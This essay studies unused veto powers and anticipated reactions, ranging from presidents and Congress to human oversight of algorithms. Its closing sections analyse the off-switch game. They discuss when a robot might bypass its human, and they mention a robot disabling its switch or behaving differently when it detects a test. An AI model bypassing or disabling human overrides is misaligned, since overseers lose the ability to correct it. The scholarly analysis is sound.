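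Even a real difference between the two groups of states need not come from fear of an initiative. The economist John Matsusaka found policy differences that no ballot measure could explain and concluded that they apparently came from legislators' decisions. That fits anticipation, but he points out that legislators can also learn from election returns. If voters approve a tax cut on the ballot, a legislator may learn that her district dislikes taxes more than she had thought and support further cuts to please it. She would do this even if no further initiatives were possible.

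The evidence on initiatives is weaker than the evidence on spending and riders, because states with and without initiatives differ in many other ways and studies disagree on whether there is a general effect. For presidents, the direction of the effect is fairly well established, and researchers mostly dispute its size and how much of it other powers explain.

### When the proposer gives up too much

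When Congress weakens a bill more than the president would have insisted on, he signs it, so the mistake leaves little trace. Bills that drew veto threats provide some evidence. Presidents signed 133 of the 186 threatened bills that reached them, although about half of the provisions they had objected to remained across all 186. Some of these threats must have been bluffs, or at least opening bids, so a committee that removed everything the president objected to would sometimes have given up provisions he was prepared to accept. But he may have signed some bills only because Congress had removed the half of the provisions he objected to most, so the figures cannot show how often a concession was unnecessary.

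The honeymoon that McCarty's model predicts might be another case, if early in a president's term Congress holds back a bill that the same president would have signed later. According to Cameron, McCarty found support for the honeymoon in the timing of vetoes, which were rarer early in the term. More ordinary explanations are that Congress needs time to pass bills, and that a president who has just won an election may agree with more of what it sends. To distinguish the honeymoon from these explanations, a researcher would need to find bills that Congress shelved in a president's first year and passed without much change in the third year.

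## When an unused power has no effect

American presidents veto a few bills in most Congresses, which reminds legislators that the power is real. Other powers go unused for decades or even centuries, and some no longer influence anything. An unused power can be in one of four conditions, depending on whether its holder could use it and whether the proposer expects them to.

| | Proposer expects the holder to act | Proposer does not expect it |
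|---|---|---|
| Holder can act | Working unused veto | Standby control |
| Holder cannot act | Bluff | Dead letter |

A president who wants to spend less than Congress does often has a working unused veto, because Congress lowers the figure beforehand. A bluff can produce the same concession with nothing behind it, as when drivers slow down for a speed-camera box that has no camera inside. (A president who threatens to veto a bill she would really sign is bluffing about her intentions, but she does have the power.)

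The Icelandic president's position in May 2004 was close to standby control, in which the holder of a power would step in if something went wrong, whether or not the proposer knows it. President Grímsson could refuse the media law and was willing to, but his refusal came as a shock, so the parliamentary majority had probably not drafted the law with him in mind. At a Polish job centre, the clerks' power to refuse profiles was a dead letter because their manager had forbidden them to use it. The scorecard's results did not depend on how the clerks might react anyway.

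In all four conditions, the record contains no refusals until something unusual happens. The proposer's expectation determines whether the power changes proposals, and the holder's capacity determines what happens if a bad proposal arrives. A power the holder cannot use can therefore shape decisions for years if proposers expect its use, while a usable power can have no effect on decisions if they don't.

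### How a power lapses

No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. Canada's federal government has not disallowed a provincial law since 1943, although the constitution still permits it. Both powers are usually described as lapsed.

Powers that nobody expects to be used belong in the right-hand column of the table, but their row is harder to determine. If the king withheld his assent to a bill tomorrow, the bill would stay blocked only if ministers, judges and officials treated the refusal as valid. After three centuries without a refusal, they might not. A constitutional power works only if other people go along with it, so it can weaken when people stop expecting its use, whereas a sugar cube stays just as soluble whether or not anyone expects it to dissolve.

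Richard Albert, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, calls this process constitutional desuetude. In his account, a provision stops binding political actors once they and their predecessors have knowingly left it unused for a long time and publicly repudiated it. The repudiation matters because disuse alone is ambiguous. A president may have signed every bill because she thinks refusing would be improper, or because no bill was bad enough to refuse. The predecessors' conduct matters too, because one president's promise never to refuse a bill need not bind the next.

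The more often the holder of a power has had a good reason to use it and has not, the less a proposer should expect it to be used. No fixed number of years without use makes a power ineffective. Iceland's president used one that had lain idle for almost sixty years, but a power could lose its credibility much faster than that.

Suppose ministers think it equally likely that a president's veto is still in force or has lapsed. If it is in force, she will refuse a provocative bill 80% of the time. If it has lapsed, she will sign everything. As in the earlier example, ministers lose 100 points if she refuses a bill and 10 if they soften it, so they soften any bill that has more than a 10% chance of being refused. For a provocative bill, they put that chance at 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so they normally soften such bills.

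Then a reckless colleague sends her a provocative bill and she signs it. The chance that the veto is still alive falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

The chance that she would refuse the next provocative bill is now about 13%, still high enough to keep the ministers careful. If she signs a second one, it drops to about 3% and they stop softening their bills. A hundred harmless bills would have left their estimate at 40%, because she would have signed those in either case.

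By this reasoning, Canada's power lost credibility because the federal government left alone provincial laws that it strongly disliked. The years since 1943 matter only because they gave the government more chances to do so. The reasoning also implies that a veto can keep its influence indefinitely if proposers are always careful, since the holder never has to pass up an occasion to use it.

Real ministers leave office, and their successors may not know that their predecessors softened drafts to avoid a veto. A new minister who sees only that presidents have signed every bill for sixty years may conclude that the veto no longer matters. That is the exercise fallacy, but if enough people commit it, the veto stops influencing bills, just as it would if the president had given it up. Its influence can return when someone sends her a bill she is willing to refuse.

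### Power and luck

Even a veto that everyone takes seriously has no effect if its holder already likes what the proposer wants to do. Brian Barry called this luck, which he defined as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005). He used the term decisiveness for how much trying improves a person's chances. Power depends instead on how much opposition a person could overcome, whether or not there is any. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

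Suppose a conservation officer can block any building permit her town wants to issue. This year the town wants to issue 100 permits and she likes 95 of them, so her luck is 0.95. She can get what she wants every time by blocking the other five, so her decisiveness is 0.05. The next year, a newly elected council wants to issue 100 permits and she likes only 40 of them. Her luck falls to 0.40 and her decisiveness rises to 0.60, but her power is the same in both years.

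But if the new council learns what she will block and stops proposing it, she again gets what she wants without trying, which is luck under Barry's wording. Yet she would stop getting what she wants if the town abolished her right to block permits. To separate luck from power here, we have to ask what she would get without the power, which can differ from what she gets when she has it and does nothing.

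Dowding, who defended measuring power by resources, extended Barry's idea to whole groups. He argued that some people are systematically lucky because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists. Governments that must win the next election cannot risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists keep their position without having to defend it. He allowed that politicians may also fear what business would do. He proposed testing whether capitalists have power or only luck by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

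This test is sensible but incomplete. It shows whether capitalists could fight back, but they might well be able to even if no politician had ever considered that possibility. They would then have both power and luck, and the luck would explain why policy had suited them so far.

Lukes and Haglund reject the idea of systematic luck. Winning a lottery once may be luck, they say, but chance alone is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching a group's interests. They think the match lasts because unequal power reproduces itself. Capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what investors do. They also think the contrast between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries suggests that political choices, not fate, determine how much power capitalists have.

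Part of this reply is an objection to the word "luck", but Dowding said explicitly that he did not mean simple chance. A lasting match between what people want and what they get can have a cause that gives them no power. For example, commuters who happen to share a railway line with most of a country's senior officials may have excellent trains for decades. If the commuters wanted later trains and the officials did not, the timetable would not change.

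The point about investors is stronger. Suppose investors came to favour high spending on schools and invested where governments provided it. If governments then spent more on schools, policy would be following what investors wanted. Under Nagel's definition that is power, even if no investor had meant to influence anyone. The commuters would not have power under this definition.

Lukes and Haglund are also right that looking at a single moment can mislead. They cite John Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners, who fought the mine owners openly before they acquiesced. Someone who arrived at the end would have found little conflict and might have called the owners lucky. The earlier fights suggest that the miners were silent partly because they had lost. Likewise, a legislature that seems to agree with its president may have stopped arguing after she vetoed several of its bills, so it helps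 to know how the agreement came about.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, became unusually aggressive. It sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked it at public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations. Many people concluded that the agency had gotten out of control because Congress had not been supervising it.

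That conclusion fitted a common view that Congress did not control American regulators. It seldom held oversight hearings, paid little attention to agencies' budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested this view against the opposite one, that Congress controlled what agencies decided. They had pointed out a year earlier, in a shorter account called *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, that both views predict few hearings. Hearings take time and effort, so Congress would save them for agencies that misbehave, and an agency that fears them will not misbehave. They compared the threat of hearings to a "club behind the door", which Congress needs to use less often when the threat is more effective.

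This is an example of observational equivalence, in which two different explanations predict the same visible behaviour. Counting hearings could not show which explanation was right, so Weingast and Moran examined whether the FTC's choice of cases followed the wishes of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it.

They measured those wishes with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100. The scores alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. They compared the subcommittee's scores from 1964 to 1976 with the kinds of cases the FTC brought. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, one of the new consumer laws, and a smaller share under the older Robinson-Patman Act, which protected small businesses.

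They used these findings to reinterpret the clash of 1979. For most of the previous decade, the subcommittee had been more liberal than the full Senate and had encouraged the FTC's activism. As late as 1977, Congress was criticising the agency for writing rules too slowly. But after the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen to six members, only two of whom had served on it before, and the average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Between 1977 and 1979 its average ADA score dropped from 57 to 26, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and the new one punished it for that.

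The reinterpretation is persuasive about how the FTC became so active, but less so about how tightly Congress controlled it. The statistical estimates stop in 1976, just before the largest change in the subcommittee. After that change, the agency did not comply until Congress imposed sanctions, which is roughly how an independent agency would have behaved. Weingast and Moran answer that the FTC already had many cases under way and could not drop them at once, and that its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff to the committee's old leadership. Both explanations are plausible, but both imply that control was slow or incomplete when it mattered most.

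According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of student notes, the statistics in the 1983 article also had serious flaws, and Weingast and Moran redid the work with Randall Calvert in 1986.

The political scientist Terry Moe criticized the study in 1987. According to student notes on his article, Wikisum's *Moe*, he objected mainly to its logic, because the theory of congressional control shows how Congress could control an agency but not that it does. Members of Congress want to be re-elected and have many other things to do, so they will often leave an agency alone even when it has drifted from what they want. If so, an agency that Congress neglects gets as few hearings as one it controls perfectly.

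Moe also doubted that Congress's sanctions were strong. If Congress cuts the budget of an agency that enforces a law too little, the agency will enforce it even less. New legislation is hard to pass, and the president, who may want something different from Congress, chooses the agency's leaders. By Moe's account, President Richard Nixon started the FTC's transformation by appointing two successive chairmen who cleared out patronage appointees and turned it into an active consumer agency, while many in Congress resisted losing jobs they could hand out.

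If Moe is right about Nixon, the correlation between the subcommittee's scores and the caseload could be misleading. Public concern about consumer protection grew during these years and could have influenced the subcommittee, the White House and the FTC. The caseload would then have followed the scores even if the agency had ignored the subcommittee.

The same ambiguity arises with the postal routes that brought free mail delivery to rural areas around 1900, which Whittington and Carpenter discuss in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*. Among closely contested districts, those held by Republicans got eleven times as many routes as those held by Democrats, and other researchers took this as decisive evidence that Congress was in charge. But the president was also a Republican and led his party, so he had as much reason as Congress to favour Republican districts, and his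 Post Office Department handed out the routes.

Whittington and Carpenter add that Congress may stay quiet because it dislikes what the executive is doing but finds it too difficult to reverse, or because it doesn't know enough to object. American intelligence agencies, for example, long worked with little congressional oversight, partly because secrecy made them hard to monitor. Congress's silence about these agencies is poor evidence that it was getting what it wanted.

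Weingast and Moran were therefore right that a scarcity of hearings does not prove that an agency is independent, but as Moe argued, it does not prove that Congress controls the agency either. One alternative is to ask the officials who are supposed to anticipate these reactions. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives about how much influence the president and Congress had over their agencies. Such answers are more direct evidence of what officials expect than the number of hearings is, though officials may exaggerate the influence of people they want to flatter or blame.

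### Three tests

The FTC study used one of three tests that can distinguish the possibilities. It checked what happens when the holder's preferences change while the power stays the same. If proposals follow the new preferences, the proposer is probably paying attention to the holder. If they do not, the earlier match between proposals and preferences may have been luck.

The change must come from something that does not also affect the proposer, and the FTC evidence is weakest on this point. The change must also be one that would make the holder use the power. In the agenda-setter model, suppose the status quo is 20 and the legislature's ideal is 80. A president who moves from 50 to 70 gets the same bill as before, because she would accept 80 at either position. If she moves from 50 to 30 instead, she would veto 80, so the bill falls to 40. A researcher who saw only the first move might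 wrongly conclude that the veto had no effect.

Another test is to grant or withdraw the power. If the proposer behaves differently afterwards, the power has an effect. The withdrawal has to be public because the effect depends on what the proposer expects, which also means that this test cannot distinguish a working veto from a bluff. Taking the camera out of a speed-camera box at night will not change how anyone drives the next morning, but taking the box away probably will.

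The legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an agency's rule without passing a new law, shows another difficulty. Weingast and Moran reported that 193 statutes contained one, and the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. A researcher could compare the rules that agencies proposed before and after the ruling. But Congress could still set agencies' budgets and hold hearings, so even if the rules stayed the same, agencies might still have been anticipating Congress's reactions because of those powers.

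The remaining test is to present the holder with a case that ought to trigger the power, as Dowding suggested for capitalists and as the media law did in Iceland. This is the only one of the three tests that shows whether the holder can and will act, though it does not show whether the proposer expected the holder to do so. It can also be dangerous, because if the holder does not act, the bad proposal goes through. Where possible, it is better to use a planted case that someone can withdraw in time, provided the holder does not know it is a test.

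| Condition | Holder's preferences change | Power publicly withdrawn | A case that ought to trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working unused veto | Proposals follow | Proposals change | Holder blocks it |
| Bluff | Proposals follow | Proposals change | It goes through |
| Standby control | No change | No change at first | Holder blocks it |
| Dead letter | No change | No change | It goes through |

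The table assumes that the holder and the proposer want different things, since otherwise the proposer would have nothing to anticipate. Changing preferences and withdrawing the power give the same results in every row, so a researcher can use whichever test is available, but also needs a triggering case to identify a single row.

A triggering case may also move a power from one row to another. Until the president refused to sign a bill in June 2004, Icelandic governments had seen presidents sign bills for almost sixty years. Afterwards, anyone drafting a controversial bill had good reason to consider whether the president would sign it. The Althingi's behaviour after the refusal is therefore poor evidence of what it had expected before.

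## Control that does not depend on being anticipated

Before June 2004, Iceland's president could have stopped a bill even if no minister had thought about the veto while drafting it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit argues that a power to interfere with someone matters to that person's freedom even if its holder never uses it and the person never adjusts to it.

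### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him work, travel and speak as he likes, and has no plans to stop. Nobody interferes with the slave, but everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. Writers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, call this domination and conclude that the slave is unfree. Pettit equates freedom with not being subject to the will of another person, "even a benevolent other".

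Pettit takes part of his argument from Isaiah Berlin. Thomas Hobbes had held that people are unfree only if something blocks the option they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He compared options to doors and held that a person is free only if every door is open, including those the person would never choose. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any of these doors at will, a person who walks through one does so only because the doorkeeper allows it.

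A slave who flatters his master may reduce the risk of punishment almost to nothing, but he is still in the master's power, so freedom can't be only a matter of how likely interference is. He resembles the officials in Friedrich's examples because he adjusts his behavior to a reaction he anticipates. Another slave may never think about his master, but on the republican view he is no freer than the first.

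Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, a person passes if they can look another in the eye without fear of intimidation or rebuke. A slave who trusts his master completely would count as free if the test were taken literally, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a definition.

Pettit distinguishes active control from virtual or standby control. A person actively controls someone's choice by hindering an option in advance, or by being set to hinder it if the other person picks it. A person has standby control if they are not set to hinder anything but could if they came to want to.

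A herdsman who lets his cattle wander but would turn back any that headed for a cliff controls where they go, even if he sits still all day and the cattle know nothing of his intentions. By Pettit's definitions, his control over the path to the cliff is active. If he did not care where the cattle went but could use a horse and a dog to turn them if he changed his mind, he would have only standby control. Grímsson was like the watchful herdsman in May 2004. Calling his position standby control therefore uses the term in a stronger sense than Pettit's, since it requires that the holder would step in, not merely that he could.

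### Does unlikely interference count?

Critics of the republican view think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) imagines a man strong enough to exploit everyone around him but so shy and reclusive that the chance of his doing so is "practically nil". The neighbours do not adjust to his wishes, and Kramer denies that the man's strength significantly reduces their freedom. He says a republican has to conclude that the man has severely curtailed it. Ian Carter has argued similarly. Gerald Gaus, another critic, imagined a former Soviet general who secretly keeps the ability to launch a nuclear missile. Everyone is less safe because of him, but it sounds odd to say that everyone is less free.

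Kramer accounts for threats by measuring freedom by the combinations of things a person can do. A slave whose master would lock him up for disobeying can disobey this morning or go for a walk this afternoon, but not both. The master's readiness to punish has therefore removed a combination of options, even if he has never punished anyone. Kramer defines unfreedom to cover what other people are disposed to do as well as what they actually do. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in the historian Quentin Skinner, that people are unfree only if they know that someone is preventing them.

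By this definition, the watchful herdsman restricts his cattle even if they never notice him. Pettit and Kramer therefore agree about a power holder who would step in, but disagree about one who could and would not. Moen describes Kramer, Carter and Hillel Steiner as holding that someone's merely having the power to interfere with you does not make you unfree.

Probability can also explain much of what seems wrong with the kindly master. If there is a 1% chance each year that he turns cruel, the chance that he does so within thirty years is about 26%. A slave planning his life has good reason to worry about that. The recluse differs because his chance of turning on his neighbours stays near zero however long they live beside him.

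Republicans reply that the source of a person's safety matters as well as the amount. A court that can restrain a strong man protects his neighbours whatever he comes to want, while his good nature protects them only as long as it lasts. So republicans can admit that he is very unlikely to interfere and still deny that neighbours who rely on his good nature are free. I find this persuasive as an account of what is wrong with slavery, but less so for Gaus's general, where the danger he poses seems to matter more than anyone's dependence on him.

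Kramer makes another objection, to a similar view held by the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds. Officials in any legal system could act together to remove any opportunity a citizen has, if necessary by killing the citizen. If people are free to do something only when nobody could choose to take that opportunity away, then nobody living under a government is free to do anything.

Republicans answer by asking who controls the power. A man who wants to drink less may give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only a day after he asks. She restricts him, but on his own instructions, so she does not dominate him. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, applies the same idea to governments. He requires citizens to share equally in controlling what the state does in their name. This avoids Kramer's conclusion in principle, though few existing states would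 fully meet this standard.

Kramer's test is more useful for finding out whether a veto affects decisions, because a clerk who could refuse a wrong profile but never would does nothing to stop it. But Pettit's idea better describes the unemployed person's position. Without a right to a review, even someone with a conscientious clerk depended on that clerk's willingness to look.

### When the proposer takes no notice

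A watchful herdsman can control cattle that do not anticipate him, but he has to do all the work himself. He must notice when a cow strays, judge whether it is in danger and get there in time. The same is true of a person who oversees a system that does not anticipate being overruled.

In the veto model, the status quo is at 20 on the policy line, the veto holder's ideal is at 40 and the proposer's is at 80. A proposer that ignores the veto offers 80 every time. If the veto holder checks every offer, she refuses them all and the policy stays at 20.

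She ends up no further from her ideal than if a strategic proposer had offered 60. As long as she checks everything, anticipation saves her the trouble of refusing but does not bring the policy closer to what she wants.

If she checks only a random 10% of offers, she blocks those, and the policy is 80 in the other cases. The average policy is then 74, and the average distance from her ideal is 38 points.

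A strategic proposer would not necessarily treat her any better. If it offers 60, it is certain to end up 20 points from its ideal. If it offers 80, it gets everything it wants when she does not look and ends up 60 points away when she does. With p as the chance of a check, it moderates its offer only if

60p > 20

which means that p has to exceed one third.

| Share of offers she checks | Refusals if the proposer ignores her | Her average distance from her ideal | Offer from a strategic proposer | Refusals | Her average distance from her ideal |
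|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 38 points | 80 | 10% | 38 points |
| 30% | 30% | 34 points | 80 | 30% | 34 points |
| 40% | 40% | 32 points | 60 | 0% | 20 points |
| 100% | 100% | 20 points | 60 | 0% | 20 points |

If she checks less than one third of the time, the strategic proposer behaves exactly like the one that ignores her. Above one third, checking more often makes no further difference to the strategic proposer, but it still matters with the one that ignores her.

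A penalty can make up for infrequent checks if the proposer is strategic. If the proposer loses an extra L points each time it is refused, it moderates its offer when p × (60 + L) is more than 20, where p is the chance of a check. A holder who checks one offer in ten therefore needs a penalty above 140 points. Tax authorities rely on this when they audit few returns but fine the people they catch. No penalty would change the offers of a proposer that ignores the veto.

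Reading a case stops a bad offer only if she also recognises that the offer is bad and refuses it. Suppose she reads half the cases, recognises 70% of the bad offers she reads, and refuses 80% of those she recognises. She then stops 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%, of the bad offers. That is below one third, so even a strategic proposer would go on offering 80. The Polish counsellors who accepted profiles they knew to be wrong failed only at the last step, refusal.

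A holder who can tell where to look can catch more bad decisions with the same amount of work. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them bad, and she has time to review 100. If she picks at random, she will find about five of the bad ones. If a warning sign puts 40 of the 50 among the 100 she reads, she has a chance to stop most of the harm.

### What people do with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch a machine's mistakes in real work. In August 2016, the county's child welfare hotline introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of pieces of administrative data, to help staff decide which calls to investigate. For some time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato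 and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown.

Staff often made the right decision even when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgement, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher, but in 15% of the others in that range.

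Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. The system flagged the most serious cases, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that a correct calculation would not have flagged, so false flags had somewhat less effect than true ones. Some investigations of wrongly flagged cases may have been justified, because the child could still have been at risk and staff had other reasons to investigate.

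Needing a supervisor's approval did not deter Allegheny's staff as much as the Polish case might suggest. They declined to investigate about a third of flagged cases, while Polish clerks, who also had supervisors to worry about, refused fewer than one profile in a hundred. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny's staff could still hear the caller's account and consult the original records, which contained the correct information. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Because the study examined past records and was not an experiment, it cannot show how much either advantage contributed.

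These explanations suggest that staff succeeded because they had independent grounds for their decisions. They did not need to discover that the software was faulty, and apparently they never did. This was good for the children whose cases they corrected, but it means that a holder can fix many individual errors without anyone learning that the proposer needs repair. Later recruits who have only ever worked with the score may also lack those independent grounds.

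An attentive holder of override power can still let one kind of error through, because which mistakes people catch may depend on which they mind most. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

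Overruling a system can also make its decisions worse. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants could change the advice of a planning system that used sales data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) reports that the merchants' changes reduced profits overall but increased them for growing products with little sales history. The merchants seem to have helped most where the system had the least data, which fits the Allegheny finding that staff did well when they had information the score had missed.

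Green is much more pessimistic. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cited evidence that such oversight works. He read the vast majority of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for failures onto the junior staff who operate the algorithms.

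The Allegheny study describes one office with unusually good conditions, so it does not refute this, but it counts against concluding that people can never oversee algorithms effectively. Green's proposed remedy allows for such exceptions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval.

Both works predate the routine supervision of AI systems that write text or carry out long tasks. The Allegheny data end in 2017, when the proposals came from a statistical score, and Green wrote in 2021. Some newer evidence also shows people being selective, such as the child welfare workers whom Eiermann and colleagues studied and the Claude Code users who rejected plans far more often than single commands. But this evidence shows only that people disagree with AI systems, not that they catch errors. A user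 may reject a plan because it is wrong or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. The fault in Allegheny was so useful because researchers could recalculate the correct score.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a person can keep the formal authority to decide while the system shifts their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility. The argument is plausible but philosophical, and the oversight studies it draws on date from 2019 to 2023. Ji also objects that such research focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. That person also needs a chance to understand and question the decision, which is close to the republican complaint about depending on someone else's diligence.

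### Limits that need no attention

Some of the holder's work can be done in advance. Chen and colleagues describe a petrol station manager whose software recommends a price of $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager decides that the price can't go above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the two figures:

final decision = min(algorithm's decision, cap)

If a holder could set a cap at 40, her ideal point on the policy line, the outcome would be 40 every time with a proposer that always offers 80. Vetoing every offer would get her 20, which is worse for her. With the cap, she would not have to read the offers, and the proposer would not have to anticipate her.

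A cap also blocks good decisions that are unusual. Chen and colleagues show that if an algorithm keeps approaching the best decision as it gets more data, and the human rule does not improve, the cap usually brings no benefit once there is enough data. It can still help if the algorithm ignores competitors' prices, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data, but the manager may not know whether her algorithm has any of these problems.

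A cap also requires a scale on which it is easy to define how much is too much. Prices and spending have one. In Allegheny, caseworkers deciding whether a child was safe had a score from 1 to 20, but the score was wrong, and capping it would have hidden more of the families that staff managed to find.

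## Whether AI systems anticipate being overridden

How much a veto holder has to check depends on whether the proposer anticipates her reaction, so it matters whether an AI system anticipates being overridden. The Polish scorecard clearly did not account for the clerks' reactions. Systems that learn or work from written instructions may account for their overseers' reactions, depending on how those reactions reach them.

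### Three routes

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to draft letters, and an official can reject any draft. She rejects drafts that promise a payment date, because the office often misses those dates.

The system may have learned from her past rejections. If its developers trained it on thousands of old drafts marked "accepted" or "rejected", it will seldom promise a date, even if nothing in it represents the official or predicts what she will do next. Someone may instead tell it about her, for instance by adding a line to its instructions about what reviewers reject. Or a language model with information about the reviewer and the office's record of missed dates may conclude while writing that she would reject a promise, and so leave it out. This last case is closest to what Friedrich's Foreign Office officials did when they discussed how Parliament would react to a move.

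The systems behave differently when the official retires and her successor likes payment dates. A system trained on the old rejections keeps omitting the dates until someone retrains it, and a system instructed to omit them does so until someone changes the instruction. A system that reasons about its reviewer could adjust on the first day, provided it learns that the reviewer has changed.

Researchers can give the same AI system the same case several times, with a strict reviewer, a lenient one and none at all, and compare the drafts, an experiment nobody can run on Congress. The comparison is informative only if the system does not treat the exercise as a test.

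A system that learns about overrides only from past overrides needs some to have happened. If the official has accepted all 10,000 drafts, the record contains no rejected draft, even if she was ready to reject a bad one. At the Polish override rate of 0.6%, the record would contain about 60 rejected drafts, which might cover the common mistakes but probably not the rare and serious ones. Friedrich's requirement of at least one reversal is too strict for politicians but about right for such a system.

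A related limit appears in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for those that succeed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined when agents give up a familiar action that has stopped working. If switching was rare in the text the models had first learned from, reinforcement learning did not teach them to switch and made switching even rarer. The result concerns an agent's own actions, not a supervisor's, but asking for approval is also an action. By the same reasoning, an agent that hardly ever asks during training has little chance to learn when asking is rewarded.

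Language models can also learn about overrides from their training text, which includes accounts of vetoes, inspections and people switching off machines. An override that nobody has ever used could therefore affect what such a model does, much as an unused presidential power might worry an Irish minister.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known mathematical treatment of a machine that reasons about human intervention. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, bypassing the human, tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot aims to maximise the human's payoff but is unsure how much the plan is worth to her.

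Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected payoff is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

If it waits, and she always judges the plan correctly, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the human's decision is better by 3.2 points, which is the expected harm she prevents. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human never lowers the expected payoff, and that it raises the payoff whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about the plan.

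People make mistakes, however. If she decides wrongly at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

(1 − e) × 6 + e × (−3.2) = 6 − 9.2e

This exceeds 2.8, the value of acting at once, only while e is below about 35%. If the human tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 1.4, half as much. When the human's choice is unrelated to what the plan is worth, it gives the robot no useful information, and waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off.

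The error rate that the robot can tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident in the plan.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | never |

A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot might treat a competent adult the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise says that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows her to be irrational.

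A flat error rate is a crude description of human judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which strengthens the robot's case for waiting because serious mistakes are rare. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both this assumption and the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, arguing that neither is usually realistic. It finds that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

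Designers might try to make a robot defer by making it very uncertain about what its user wants, but a robot that puts too little trust in good evidence about her wishes will choose badly and be less useful to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more options.

In the veto model, a legislature that knows the president's views weakens its bills to avoid a veto. The robot in this game submits the same plan every time, and a perfect judge stops it in 40% of cases. A robot that cooperates fully can therefore be overridden often, and its override rate would fall to zero if it stopped asking.

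This follows from the assumption that the robot wants whatever the human wants. A legislature at 80 loses when a president at 40 refuses its bill, but the robot gains when the human stops a bad plan. If the robot had a fixed goal of its own, waiting would leave it worse off whenever the human refused, and uncertainty about her wishes would give it no reason to wait. Even the cooperative robot may not wait if it can find out what she wants another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

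### When the machine knows more than the human

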